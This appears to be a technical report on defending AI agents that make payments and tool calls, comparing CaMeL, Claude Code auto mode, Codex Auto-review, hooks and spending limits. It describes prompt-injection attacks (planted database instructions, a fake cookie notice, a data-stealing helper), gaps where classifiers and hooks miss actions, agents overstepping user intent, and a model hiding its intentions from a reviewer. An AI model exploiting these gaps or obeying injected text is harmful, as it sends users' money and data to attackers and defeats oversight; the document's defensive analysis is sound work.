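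For a business that sends payments, I would not treat those two results as a simple trade of five points of security for sixty points of work.

 An attacker can keep trying until one attempt gets through, which is why Willison calls a 99% detection rate a failing grade in security.

Newer models also resist the standard attacks better on their own. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran 949 attacks against agents using GPT-5.5, and none succeeded even without CaMeL, compared with 36.1% against GPT-4.1. They warn that this result does not show immunity, because adaptive attackers in large tests have broken every frontier model tried.

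### Steering a program without changing it

Untrusted data can still decide which part of a program runs. The refund program pays any order whose `late` field is true. Someone who can change that field, perhaps through the courier's tracking system, gets a refund even though the code is unchanged and the amount still comes from billing.

Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The privileged model has to write a plan for a screen it can't see, with a branch for everything that might appear. These plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about five on AgentDojo, and the agents using them kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks. When an attacker placed a fake cookie notice in an advertisement, the agent clicked on it and went to the attacker's site, because the plan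 already had a step for closing cookie notices. The researchers call this attack branch steering.

It is hard to write a policy for such an agent because the effect of `click(x, y)` depends on what is on the screen. A call to `refund(orderId, amount)` is much easier to check, and the shop can have the refund tool confirm the delivery date in a second system.

### When one agent instructs another

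CaMeL's protection can also fail when several agents work together, even if each of them uses it. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system with three agents. The first coordinated the work, the second read a database of job applicants, and the third sent messages. The user asked the system to send a summary to Julie on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to send the data to an outside email address as well.

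The first two agents correctly treated the planted text as data. The coordinator then put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The messaging agent's privileged model read the planted instruction and added a `send_email` call to its program.

The solution is to send instructions and data separately. The coordinator writes a fixed message, such as "send the provided content to the recipient", and passes the summary as a variable that the other agent's privileged model can't see. The interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool's result. Averaged over five models, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and none when instructions and data were sent separately.

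On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial tasks for several agents, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the task completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the drop was 13.4 points. The separate channel lowered the rate by another 3.2 points on average. Stronger models seem to cope better when they must plan without seeing tool results.

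Peters-Gill and colleagues ran these tests without data policies, as did Foerster and colleagues. Their results therefore support separating the two models, but neither group tested the labels and policies that would stop a tool call with the wrong recipient.

### Leaks that the labels miss

A program can reveal a secret without passing it to a tool. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, give the example of a loop that contacts a website once for each unit of a secret number. Each request looks harmless, but anyone who can read the website's log can learn the number by counting the requests. An error that occurs only when a secret meets some condition leaks one bit, and the time a program takes to run can also leak information.

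Tallam and Miller, of the security company SentinelAI, say that CaMeL omits these side channels. According to *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025), the CaMeL paper acknowledges that some remain, so it is fairer to criticise CaMeL for not solving the problem than for not disclosing it.

As a remedy, they propose a strict mode for any loop whose length depends on a secret. Inside such a loop, a call that changes something would need the user's confirmation or would not run. If the shop treated its list of late orders as secret, strict mode would apply to the refund loop, and the manager would have to confirm all 24 refunds and emails.

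### Who writes the policies, and who answers the questions

Somebody has to write a policy for every tool and keep it up to date. The CaMeL paper lists this as a limitation, along with the risk that users who are asked too many questions will approve everything. Tallam and Miller expect a company with hundreds of tools to end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. They suggest a shared rule language and three levels of risk, so that reading a calendar needs only a basic check while a payment needs the full one. They didn't test this on CaMeL.

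A safe policy can still make the agent useless for a common kind of request. Ma and colleagues give the example "Pay the bill in bill-december-2023.txt", where both the amount and the payee are in the file. Under a policy that accepts only payees named by the user, the agent will have to stop and ask the user about every such payment. A request to do everything on an online to-do list is even harder, because CaMeL's privileged model would have to write the program without knowing what is on the list.

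Kolluri and colleagues measured how much labels can reduce approval requests, using AgentDojo and OpenAI's o3-mini model. An agent that asked before every consequential action needed 48.2 approvals over the tasks it completed, averaged over five runs. Checking labels first reduced this to 32.4 with the same completion rate. FIDES, a Microsoft system that also hides untrusted text from its planning model, needed 18.8. The researchers counted the calls that failed a policy and assumed that a person would approve them, rather than asking one.

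Their own agent, Prudentia, can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of data instead of approving each action based on it. For a trusted email with ten tasks, it would ask one question instead of ten. In the shop, the manager could vouch for the list of late orders, and the program could then issue all twelve refunds without another question about where the amounts came from. The manager's only chance to notice the $900 would be while reading the list.

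## Claude Code and Codex: automated reviewers in place of human approval

An approval gate does little good when users approve almost every request, as most do. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accept 93% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's March 2026 post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Five months later, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%. Anthropic and OpenAI, which makes the coding agent Codex, now let a second model answer most of these requests in place of the user.

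Using a model as the reviewer avoids the fatigue people develop from answering many approval requests. But in Claude Code's experimental Code Mode, the reviewer reads each program once, before it runs, and doesn't check the calls inside it. This creates the same problem as when a manager approves the refund program before it has read any orders.

### How closely people check

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a careful user will approve 97 of them too. But Claude Code users turn down 39% of the plans that Claude shows them before it starts work, which suggests that they pay more attention to one large decision than to many small ones. (Some of them may just want a different plan.)

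Anthropic's better evidence comes from an experiment in which it hired 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of its real text, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even when approved.

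Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode, the automated reviewer in Claude Code, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Requiring approval from both the tester and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. Both approved the remaining 110.

The testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A manager approving 1,200 refunds one at a time would reach 50 prompts with more than 95% of the refunds still to review.

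The testers weren't risking anything of their own, so they may have been less careful than developers working on their own code, although knowing about the evaluation may have made them more careful. Anthropic also doesn't report how many safe commands auto mode would have blocked in the same sessions, which matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, whereas a $900 refund might be correct.

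Developers' own accounts support this. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, though that could be something mild, such as reading a file. The researchers recruited through LinkedIn, referrals and the survey platform Prolific, and received 583 submissions before removing duplicates, rushed answers and a few self-declared bots. They didn't aim for a representative sample or observe anyone at work.

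Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to make developers review actions much more closely. Those who were aware of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who weren't, possibly because they use agents more.

Even an attentive person can't judge a request that doesn't show what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files, and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt didn't show what the action would do to the files (a few reports fall into both groups). For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but whoever approves it also approves everything inside the script. In the same way, approving an outer call approves everything inside the program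 it runs.

### What Claude Code's classifier reads

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026. Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026) reported that it was at first available only on Team plans and only if an administrator agreed. It became the default for most individual and team subscribers in August. In current versions, most new terminal sessions on every plan start in auto mode.

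A separate model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, takes the user's place. It doesn't review everything. Anthropic documents a fixed order of checks:

1. The user's own rules come first. A deny rule blocks an action, an ask rule makes Claude Code prompt the user, and an allow rule lets the action through.
2. Claude Code then approves read-only actions and edits to files in the working folder, with a few exceptions for sensitive files.
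3. Almost everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands and calls to outside services.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, Claude receives the reason and can look for a safer way.

In auto mode, Claude Code ignores very broad allow rules, such as one that permits any Python command, because otherwise the most powerful commands would never reach the classifier.

The classifier reads the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the tool calls that Claude has made, apart from simple lookups. Claude Code removes Claude's own explanations, so that the agent can't talk the classifier into approving something. It also removes the results of tool calls, because hostile instructions usually arrive in them. A different check scans those results for hidden instructions before Claude reads them. (In many sessions, Anthropic's servers now run the review themselves,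 and what they read may differ.)

Removing the results can hide information the classifier needs. In Anthropic's example, a user asks Claude to cancel "my job" and Claude tries to cancel job abc123. The classifier can't tell whether Claude found that job in a search or made up the ID.

Suppose the shop connects its `refund` tool to Claude Code, and Claude calls it directly for each refund. The classifier would receive six refunds of $40 and then a request for $900. It wouldn't have the list of orders, so it couldn't check whether the shop owes that customer $900, but it could at least detect that the amount is unusual.

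### How often the classifier is wrong

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons through the same information and makes the final decision. Anthropic published these results in March:

| Test | Actions | Errors, first stage only | Errors, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls by Anthropic staff | 10,000 | blocked 8.5% | blocked 0.4% |
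| Real cases in which Claude overstepped | 52 | missed 6.6% | missed 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | missed 1.8% | missed 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more of the dangerous actions through. The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure for everyday use, because those cases came from real sessions. It is also the least certain, because it is based on about nine misses in 52 cases. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

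In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated the user's request as consent to it. For example, someone who writes "clean up the PR" has asked for tidier code changes but hasn't agreed to let Claude overwrite the project's history. The same could happen at the shop, where the classifier might treat "Refund the late orders" as permission for refunds of any size.

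These figures also describe an older version. The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March, and the default is now Sonnet 5.

If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. When the user approves the action, auto mode resumes. If a server does the review and returns no verdict, Claude Code denies the action.

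Users can also set limits in conversation. If the manager writes "don't refund more than $100", the classifier treats that as a reason to block larger refunds, even if its standard rules would allow them. But the classifier rereads the limit from the conversation at each check because Claude Code doesn't store it as a rule, so the limit can be lost if Claude Code drops the message to save space in a long session. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any limit that must be guaranteed.

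### Codex reviews what leaves the sandbox

By default, OpenAI's Codex runs in a sandbox where it can read files, edit a specified folder and run local commands, but has no network access. The user must approve anything beyond that. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a mode, released in April, in which a second Codex agent decides instead of the user. It considers what the user asked for, the security policy and the likely effect of the action.

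OpenAI illustrates this with a snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions from internal use. Codex carried out 9,280 of them within the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't apply. Auto-review checked the other 720, approving 713 and denying seven. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Without Auto-review, all 720 would have interrupted a user. OpenAI notes that the proportions vary with the task and the sandbox settings.

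Auto-review therefore approves about 99% of the requests it receives, a higher share than Claude Code's users approve. The two groups of requests differ, but the comparison shows why approval rates are a poor measure of how well a reviewer catches dangerous actions. Measuring that requires testing the reviewer on actions already known to be dangerous.

OpenAI ran such tests, mostly with invented cases. Auto-review denied 90.3% of the actions in which an agent went too far, for example by weakening security settings or permanently deleting something. It denied 99.3% of prompt injection attempts to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. That figure fell to 90.2% when OpenAI also counted destructive deletions and tampering with data. According to Trębacz and colleagues, most of the additional misses were not very serious, and OpenAI's researchers often agreed with the decision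 to allow them.

Auto-review scored 96.1% on a third test, MonitoringBench, which counts a success if Auto-review would reject at least one action in a harmful sequence. This is a less strict standard for payments, since several refunds could go out before the one it rejects.

When Auto-review denies an action, it gives Codex a reason, and repeated denials end the attempt. *Codex CLI Auto-Review Internals* (2026), a guide by an outside developer, describes an `/approve` command that lets a user permit one retry of one denied action. Auto-review checks the retry too, with the user's permission as additional information.

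Auto-review can also approve a program without reviewing each action it takes. If Codex wrote the refund job as a Python script, it would ask to run the script outside the sandbox, because the script would need network access to reach the payment provider. Auto-review would make one decision about that command, and its approval would cover all twelve refunds.

### Most of the evidence comes from the companies

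Anthropic and OpenAI measured their own products, and Anthropic commissioned the outside tests reported in its August post. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic used the results to strengthen the classifier, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Part of that test used attacks Anthropic never saw, so the improvement didn't come only from memorising examples.

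Trajectory Labs, another testing company, compared the two products. It hid instructions in 72 scenarios and ran each ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review.

The classifier accounts for little of auto mode's better result in this test. Anthropic's latest models resisted almost every attack by themselves, with only 0.09% succeeding when auto mode was switched off. GPT-5.6 Sol did depend on the protection around it, because 19.03% of attacks succeeded when it had full access. OpenAI had also released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the comparison.

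Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, and a model graded the harm. The percentages also leave out sessions that weren't flagged, so if auto mode sessions were flagged more often for trivial reasons, their percentage would be lower even if auto mode prevented no harm.

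*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports that automated reviewers missed some cases of overreach in AmPermBench, an academic benchmark, when the user's request was deliberately ambiguous. A summary on the developer site besthub.dev, *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, describes 128 scenarios in which Claude Code took 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 93 were edits to files in the project folder, which auto mode allows without running the classifier.

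The benchmark counts harmful edits of this kind as misses. Anthropic would answer that developers can review and reverse changes to project files. That works for code, but reversing a change to a file doesn't undo payments that another program has already sent based on that file.

### Code Mode gives the program one review

In November 2026, Anthropic added Code Mode to Claude Code. It is experimental, off by default, and works only in interactive terminal sessions with recent models. Anthropic's *Run tool calls from code with Code Mode* explains that Claude writes JavaScript that makes several tool calls, and Claude Code runs it in the user's session. Start Debugging's *How to Turn On Code Mode in Claude Code* (2026) adds that the code runs through a tool named `REPL` and can call shell commands, file edits and MCP tools, which could include the shop's `refund`.

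In auto mode, the classifier reviews the code once, before it runs. It doesn't review the calls that the code then makes. Here is what it would read about the seventh refund in each case:

```
direct call    refund({ orderId: "A-1007", amount: 900 })
Code Mode      refund({ orderId: order.id, amount: order.refundDue })
```

The classifier might have noticed the $900 in the direct call, but it can't in Code Mode because the number doesn't exist yet when the review happens. Convective's *Claude Code Code Mode*, a consultancy's guide to the feature, gives a similar example from programming, in which the classifier doesn't see a file path that the code takes from search output.

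Anthropic is stricter about direct calls. Claude Code can deny a call if a developer's own software changes the input after the server has reviewed it, because the verdict was for different input. In Code Mode, one verdict covers calls whose input nobody has seen.

Like a human reviewer, the classifier can still spot mistakes in the program's logic. But Anthropic's published error rates all predate Code Mode, and they come from reviews of individual actions. Nobody seems to have published a test of how well the classifier judges programs.

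Auto mode's classifier blocks a command that permanently deletes a whole folder if the folder's name is in a variable whose value it can't find in the conversation. Claude can then try again with the exact folder written out. The same approach would suit payments. Anthropic lets users add their own block rules, so the shop could tell the classifier to block any code that calls `refund` unless the amount is written out or the code itself limits it to $100.

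That would be a useful addition, but a model would still decide whether the code met the condition. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of permission systems, criticises commercial agents for offering users a choice between constant prompts and an automated reviewer they may have little or no control over. Custom rules give Claude Code's users some control, but they don't provide the certainty of a fixed check.

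### Rules and hooks still check each call

Claude Code itself, not a model, enforces the user's permission rules, and they still apply to calls made from code. If the shop sets a deny rule for `refund`, Claude can't use the tool at all. If the shop sets an ask rule, the manager gets a prompt for each refund, even in auto mode. The manager is then back to answering twelve requests and clicking "approve" out of habit.

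A PreToolUse hook can be more selective. This is a small program, written by the developer, that Claude Code runs before a tool call. It receives the tool's name and actual input, and can block the call or make Claude Code ask the user. The shop's $100 rule would look roughly like this:

```
call = json.load(sys.stdin)
if call["tool_input"]["amount"] > 100:
    answer("ask", "This refund is over $100.")
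```

Here `answer` stands for the few lines that return the decision. Since hooks run for calls made from code, the hook would receive 900 for the seventh refund, and the manager would get one prompt instead of twelve. The classifier's approval of the program doesn't cancel the hook's request.

Code Mode is safer than an ordinary script in this respect. Claude has always been able to write a Python script and run it with one shell command, in which case the hook receives only that command. With Code Mode, the hook receives each call inside the program separately.

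If a hook can't run or takes too long, Claude Code refuses the call. That is the right choice for payments, since a crashed hook doesn't let the $900 through, but the refusal can leave the job half done if the program has no code to handle it. The hook should therefore return "ask", which hands the decision to Claude Code, because it could time out if it contacted the manager itself and waited for a reply.

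Code that can't run in the background also stops after ten minutes. Before relying on a manager's approval in the middle of a program, the shop should test whether waiting for an answer counts toward that limit.

### Shell commands can arrive in an unexpected form

Checks on shell commands are less dependable, because the same action can be written in many ways. Convective passes on an example from Anthropic's documentation. When code runs `git push`, which uploads changes to a shared project, inside a folder named `app`, the hook may receive this:

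```
cd 'app' && git push
```

A hook that looks for commands beginning with `git push` would let through a command that has `git push` after `&&`. Convective recommends checking every part of a command. Freeact avoids this problem by splitting commands at `&&` before it asks for approval.

Splitting doesn't solve everything, because a command can also start a script or build its text from variables. Anthropic warns that, with Code Mode on, Claude can run shell commands in forms that deny and ask rules don't match. The classifier doesn't review those commands separately, so if a rule fails to match, there may be no later check.

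The shop can reduce this risk by offering `refund` as its own tool, with the amount in a separate field. The hook then compares a number with 100 instead of interpreting a line of text. Shell commands must also have no access to the payment provider's key, or the program could bypass the hook.

### Seeing what the program did

During a Code Mode session, the classifier reads the code without the values, while the user sees the tool calls in the conversation but not the code. A user watching the conversation could spot the $900 refund, but probably not in time to stop it.

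To read the code, the user presses Ctrl+O to open the transcript viewer and expands a row labelled "Code". Few people are likely to do that for every program. An organisation can collect the code automatically with a hook that matches `REPL`. According to Convective, the hook receives the source in the `tool_input.code` field. The same hook could check the code before it runs.

Code Mode won't start if the user has turned on export through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for sending logs and measurements to a monitoring system. Companies can use OpenTelemetry to collect records of what Claude Code does on their developers' computers, but they have to give up those records to use Code Mode.

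The restriction prevents Code Mode from running in a session that the company believes it is monitoring through the export, but it may tempt developers to switch the export off. Anthropic's *Monitoring usage* explains that administrators can set the export centrally, in managed settings, or leave each developer to set it. A developer who controls the setting could remove it and start Code Mode, and the company would stop receiving records. The company can prevent this by also blocking Code Mode, which requires setting one variable to `0` in managed settings.

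Hooks can record the calls in the meantime, although a complete log also needs the decisions and results.

### A classifier is not a security boundary

Critics say that a classifier can't be a security boundary, which has to hold even when someone is trying to get past it. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that auto mode works better than asking people to approve one action after another. But he points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, and he wants independent confirmation of the results on prompt injection.

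Willison also describes an attack that he thinks no version of auto mode could stop. In it, the agent follows a software package's instructions to fetch some files with a helper program before running the tests. The request is ordinary, but the helper sends the user's data to the attacker. The classifier couldn't identify the attack without information about what the helper does. Willison would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

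Anthropic has reportedly taken much the same view of auto mode's limits. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* says that a security researcher reported a working attack, and that Anthropic replied that the classifier is best-effort and comes with no guarantee. A determined attacker can combine steps that each look harmless, and the real boundary is operating system isolation together with network traffic controls. Code Mode might make some of those combinations easier to spot, since the steps may all appear in one program, but that is untested.

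Anthropic's documentation likewise tells users that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and shouldn't replace their own review of sensitive operations. Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI report that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands it should have stopped. They also warn that Auto-review won't reliably catch a model that hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmless-looking request or do its damage inside the sandbox.

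Both companies therefore present the reviewer as one layer among several. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes some of the other layers in the company's own use of Codex. Codex must run in a sandbox, and a network policy allows expected addresses, blocks known bad ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. If Auto-review approved the command in Willison's example, such a policy could still stop the helper from sending the data to an unknown server.

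The argument is sound for stolen data and deleted files, but weaker for the refund program, because isolation doesn't stop a wrong amount sent through a permitted tool. In Claude Code, only the shop's own rules and hooks would check the amount before the money was sent, and the $100 hook checks each refund separately. If the same bad data had set the refund at $95 for each of the 1,200 late orders, every refund would have passed, and the shop would have paid out $114,000.

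## Spending limits for a single run

A rule that checks each refund separately can let 1,200 small mistakes through. To cap the loss, the host has to keep a running total of what the run has paid and refuse any refund that would take it past a limit. With a limit of $1,000, the host would pay ten of the $95 refunds and refuse the eleventh, so the shop would lose $950 instead of $114,000. The host must also add each refund to the total before sending it, because a program can request all of its refunds at once.

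### What each kind of limit controls

Developers can limit a run in at least five ways, but only the first two directly limit side effects:

| Limit | What it controls | Effect on the refund program |
|---|---|---|
| Money | The total paid | Stops refunds past the limit but ignores emails |
| Number of calls | How many actions the program takes | Allows a set number of refunds of any size |
| Calls per minute | How fast the program acts | Gives people more time to notice a mistake |
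| Running time | How long the program can continue | Could still let all twelve refunds out within a second |
| Model tokens | The bill for using the model | Is about the same for 12 orders as for 1,200 |

Some of these limits are more useful together. For example, a program limited to ten calls a minute and one hour of running time can make only about 600 calls. Emails cost the shop almost nothing, so a spending limit would barely restrict them, and they need their own call limit.

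A token limit offers some protection when a model calls tools directly, because the model has to write every request and eventually runs out of tokens. A program removes that protection, because the model writes a loop once and the program can then send any number of refunds without using another token.

Limiting the number of steps is also a poor substitute for limiting spending. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) tested an agent that kept retrying a task on several agent frameworks, with a spending cap of about half a cent. On frameworks that limited only steps or turns, the agent spent up to 14 times that amount. Khan also collected 63 confirmed reports of budget overruns from 21 software projects, including one user who unintentionally spent about $2,150. Khan looked specifically for such failures, so the collection doesn't show how common they are. These overruns were in bills for model use,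 not payments made through tools, but the arithmetic of a limit is the same for both.

### One count for the whole job

The host has to keep the running total of refunds, and every call in the run has to use that same total. The program can't be relied on to keep it, because the model writes the program and may get the sum wrong or leave it out. Hidden instructions in a delivery note could also cause the model to omit it.

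Like the limits in an approved plan, the count must carry over when a run pauses. If every refund needs approval in Cloudflare's runtime, each pass sends at most one new refund. A count that restarted with each pass would never exceed $900, so the full $1,340 would go out despite a $1,000 limit. The host should count real payments but not replayed results.

A per-run limit resets with each new run. If the program fails after six refunds and the model writes another program, the new one can spend another $1,000. The shop therefore needs a second limit, shared by both programs, for the whole task or the day.

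The same problem arises when an agent starts other agents. *Concordat* (2026) describes software that takes each new agent's allowance out of its parent's budget, so that the two can't spend the same money. In an early version, a parent could increase its own budget by giving another agent a negative allowance. The shop's host needs protection against this too, because a "refund" of −$500 would otherwise lower the running total and make room for another $500 in payments.

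### Reserving money before sending it

A reservation sets money aside before the host sends a payment, so that no other call can use it. Suppose the limit is B, the run has already spent some money and reserved some more, and a new refund costs c. The host allows the refund only if:

```
spent + reserved + c ≤ B
```

The full procedure has five steps:

1. The host reads c from the call's actual arguments and refuses the call if c isn't a positive number.
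2. In one indivisible step, it checks the condition above and, if there is room, adds c to `reserved` and saves the new total. If there isn't room, it refuses the call.
3. It sends the payment.
4. If the payment succeeds, the host moves c from `reserved` to `spent`. If the payment definitely didn't happen, it subtracts c from `reserved`.
5. If the outcome is unknown, it leaves c in `reserved`.

"Indivisible" means that no other call can read or change the totals between the check and the addition. A lock or a database transaction can ensure this.

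Only step 2 increases the sum of `spent` and `reserved`, and it never raises the sum above B. Every dollar the shop has paid, or might have paid, is included in one of the two totals. The shop therefore can't pay more than B, as long as every payment goes through the host and the payment provider never sends more than the requested amount.

If Cloudflare's host crashes before recording the result of the fourth refund, the $40 stays reserved under step 5 until someone asks the payment provider what happened. This may block a later refund that would have fitted within the limit, but releasing the money too early could let the run exceed it. If the host retries a payment, the retry needs its own reservation unless the provider recognises it as a duplicate.

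*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) applies much the same procedure to model-written programs. When a TypeScript program requests an action, the host puts the request through the same checks as other calls. It saves a reservation before it contacts an outside service. The host doesn't treat a timeout or a crash as evidence that nothing happened. If the outcome remains unclear and there is no better measurement, it charges the full reserved amount.

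Zhang's system, though, reserves resources such as calls, bytes and processing time, and its counts of model use don't represent money. In Zhang's tests, it produced no unauthorised effects and no wrongful refusals, each out of 119 cases. Those figures cover the whole system, so they don't show how well its budgets work on their own.

*Agent libOS* also includes a preliminary check that doesn't reserve anything, which would help with approvals. The host could check whether the $900 refund still fits within the limit before asking the manager, and reserve the money only after the manager approves. That way, a request waiting overnight wouldn't block smaller refunds. The host would have to check the limit again after the approval, because other refunds may have used up the remaining money.

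### The refund program with a $1,000 limit

Suppose the program sends its refunds one at a time. The first six bring the total to $240. The seventh would bring the total to $1,140, so the host refuses that refund. If the program can continue after a refusal, it pays the other five customers, and the total comes to $440.

Now suppose it sends all twelve at once, and the host updates its total only after each payment. The total is still zero at every check, so even the $900 refund fits under the $1,000 limit. The host allows all twelve, and the shop pays out $1,340.

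Reservations prevent this, but the result depends on which refund arrives first. If it is the $900 one, the host makes these decisions:

```
refund    total before    total if allowed    decision
$900      $0              $900                allow
$40       $900            $940                allow
$40       $940            $980                allow
$40       $980            $1,020              refuse
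```

It also refuses the remaining eight refunds of $40. The limit has worked, since the shop pays only $980. But $900 of that is the mistake, and nine customers who were owed refunds get nothing.

The $900 refund goes through if at most two others arrive before it. If the twelve arrive in random order, that happens one time in four. The shop pays $980 in that case and $440 otherwise.

Khan tested the same kind of race with three agents sharing a budget of 60 units. Each agent made one model call that cost 23 units, so three calls cost 69. When the agents checked the budget before calling and recorded the cost afterwards, they overspent in all 30 trials. When they reserved an estimated 31 units under a lock, they overspent in none of 30. The conditions were nearly identical each time, so the trials show how the race works but not how often it would happen elsewhere.

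Because the estimate was high, only one call could go ahead, although two would have fitted within the limit. Khan's default method reserves four to six times what a model call eventually costs, because nobody knows the length of the answer in advance. Refunds are easier to reserve for, since each request includes the exact amount.

Khan also wrote a version in the programming language Rust that lets the compiler reject code in which two agents use the same part of a budget. An ordinary lock works just as well if developers use it correctly, but the compiler catches them when they forget.

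Two of the existing spending controls that Khan tested, an AgentGuard-style callback and the LiteLLM proxy, checked the budget only after each model call returned, so they could overspend by one call before stopping. That may be tolerable when a call costs a fraction of a cent, but in the refund program the extra call could be for $900.

### A total limit needs a limit on each refund

A total limit caps the loss, but it doesn't ensure that the right refunds are paid. If the shop also holds any refund over $100 for the manager to approve, the $900 request waits wherever it comes in the order, and the other eleven customers get their refunds, which total $440.

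The shop would still need its rule of one refund per order. Without it, a program could make six refunds of $40, then split the $900 into payments of $100 and get seven of them through, for a total of $940.

The total limit also has to suit the job. A legitimate run of 1,200 refunds at $40 would cost $48,000, so the shop might set a limit of $50,000. If bad data changed every refund to $95, the program could send 526 of them, worth $49,970, before the host stopped it.

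Smaller runs would reveal the mistake sooner. The shop could process 100 orders at a time with a limit of $5,000 per run, which leaves some room above the expected $4,000. If each refund were $95, the first run would stop after 52 refunds, having paid out $4,940, and someone could investigate before the next run started.

### A policy language with budgets and risk scores

These limits are easier to review and reuse if developers keep them in one place instead of writing them into the refund tool. *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) proposes a small policy language for writing such rules. A policy can allow, refuse or modify a call, or require approval for it. The rules can restrict a tool's arguments and limit calls, retries, cost and rate. In one example, an agent may run at most ten shell commands per minute.

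The system also gives each call a risk score R, which is a weighted sum of three scores for the tool, its arguments and the context:

```
R = w_t · r(tool) + w_a · r(args) + w_c · r(context)
```

A call needs approval if the score R reaches a chosen threshold. R can combine several warning signs, but a safe-looking context could offset a dangerous amount. The shop would do better to enforce the $100 rule with a fixed restriction on the argument, which the language supports.

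Its cost limit would also need some adjustment. In the paper's example, each tool has a fixed cost, so writing any file uses two units. If `refund` worked the same way, a $900 refund would use no more of the budget than a $40 one. The published algorithm also has no reservation step and updates its totals only after a tool runs. If a host ran it for several calls at once, all twelve refunds could pass.

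Sigdel and Baral tested five levels of protection by replaying recorded sequences of tool calls with simulated tools. They altered 20% of the eligible calls to make them unsafe or invalid, and also simulated faults such as timeouts. They did 225 runs, 45 at each level.

| Protection | Unsafe calls blocked | Safe calls blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 35.6% |
| Checks on the format of arguments | 0% | 0% | 35.6% |
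| Plus lists of allowed and denied tools | 0% | 0% | 35.6% |
| Plus argument rules and budgets | 59.7% | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| Plus approvals and redaction | 68.1% | 6.7% | 6.7% |

The allowed and denied lists stopped none of the unsafe calls. This is consistent with the refund program, where the tool is permitted but the amount is wrong. The improvement came when Sigdel and Baral added argument rules and budgets together, so the results don't show how much the budgets contributed. At the strictest level, only about three of the 45 runs were completed.

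The test replayed fixed sequences of individual calls, without a language model or any model-written programs. An agent might recover from refusals better than these sequences did, or it might look for a way around them.

### Approvals that fit only one refund

The manager's approval of a $40 refund should never authorize the $900 one. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, LeanGuard, that ties each approval to the exact action it was meant for. The researchers used Lean to prove that LeanGuard's decisions follow its written rules. Lean is a programming language in which people can also write mathematical proofs for a computer to check.

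When an action needs confirmation, the host prepares a proposal that includes the tool, its arguments, the affected record, the details shown to the user, and a fingerprint of the stored data the decision depends on. The confirmation works once, and only for that proposal.

This would prevent the double approval possible with Cloudflare's `approve()`, because a duplicate of the approval for the sixth refund wouldn't match the seventh. If a colleague refunded order A-1007 by phone while the manager was deciding, the fingerprint would change and the approval would no longer count.

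The shop would have to choose the data for the fingerprint carefully. If the fingerprint included the run's total spending, the first refund would invalidate every other approval the manager had already given.

LeanGuard also records a reservation before it runs a tool. An action allowed only once becomes unavailable as soon as the host records the reservation, even if no result has arrived. If the outcome is unknown, the reservation stays in place and any quota it used still counts as used.

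Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard on 278 tasks from τ²-bench, a customer service benchmark, with five models from the Qwen family. Without LeanGuard, agents made at least 33 changes that the rules forbid, and with it they made none. The researchers acknowledge that the absence of forbidden changes follows from the design, because LeanGuard runs only the calls its rules allow.

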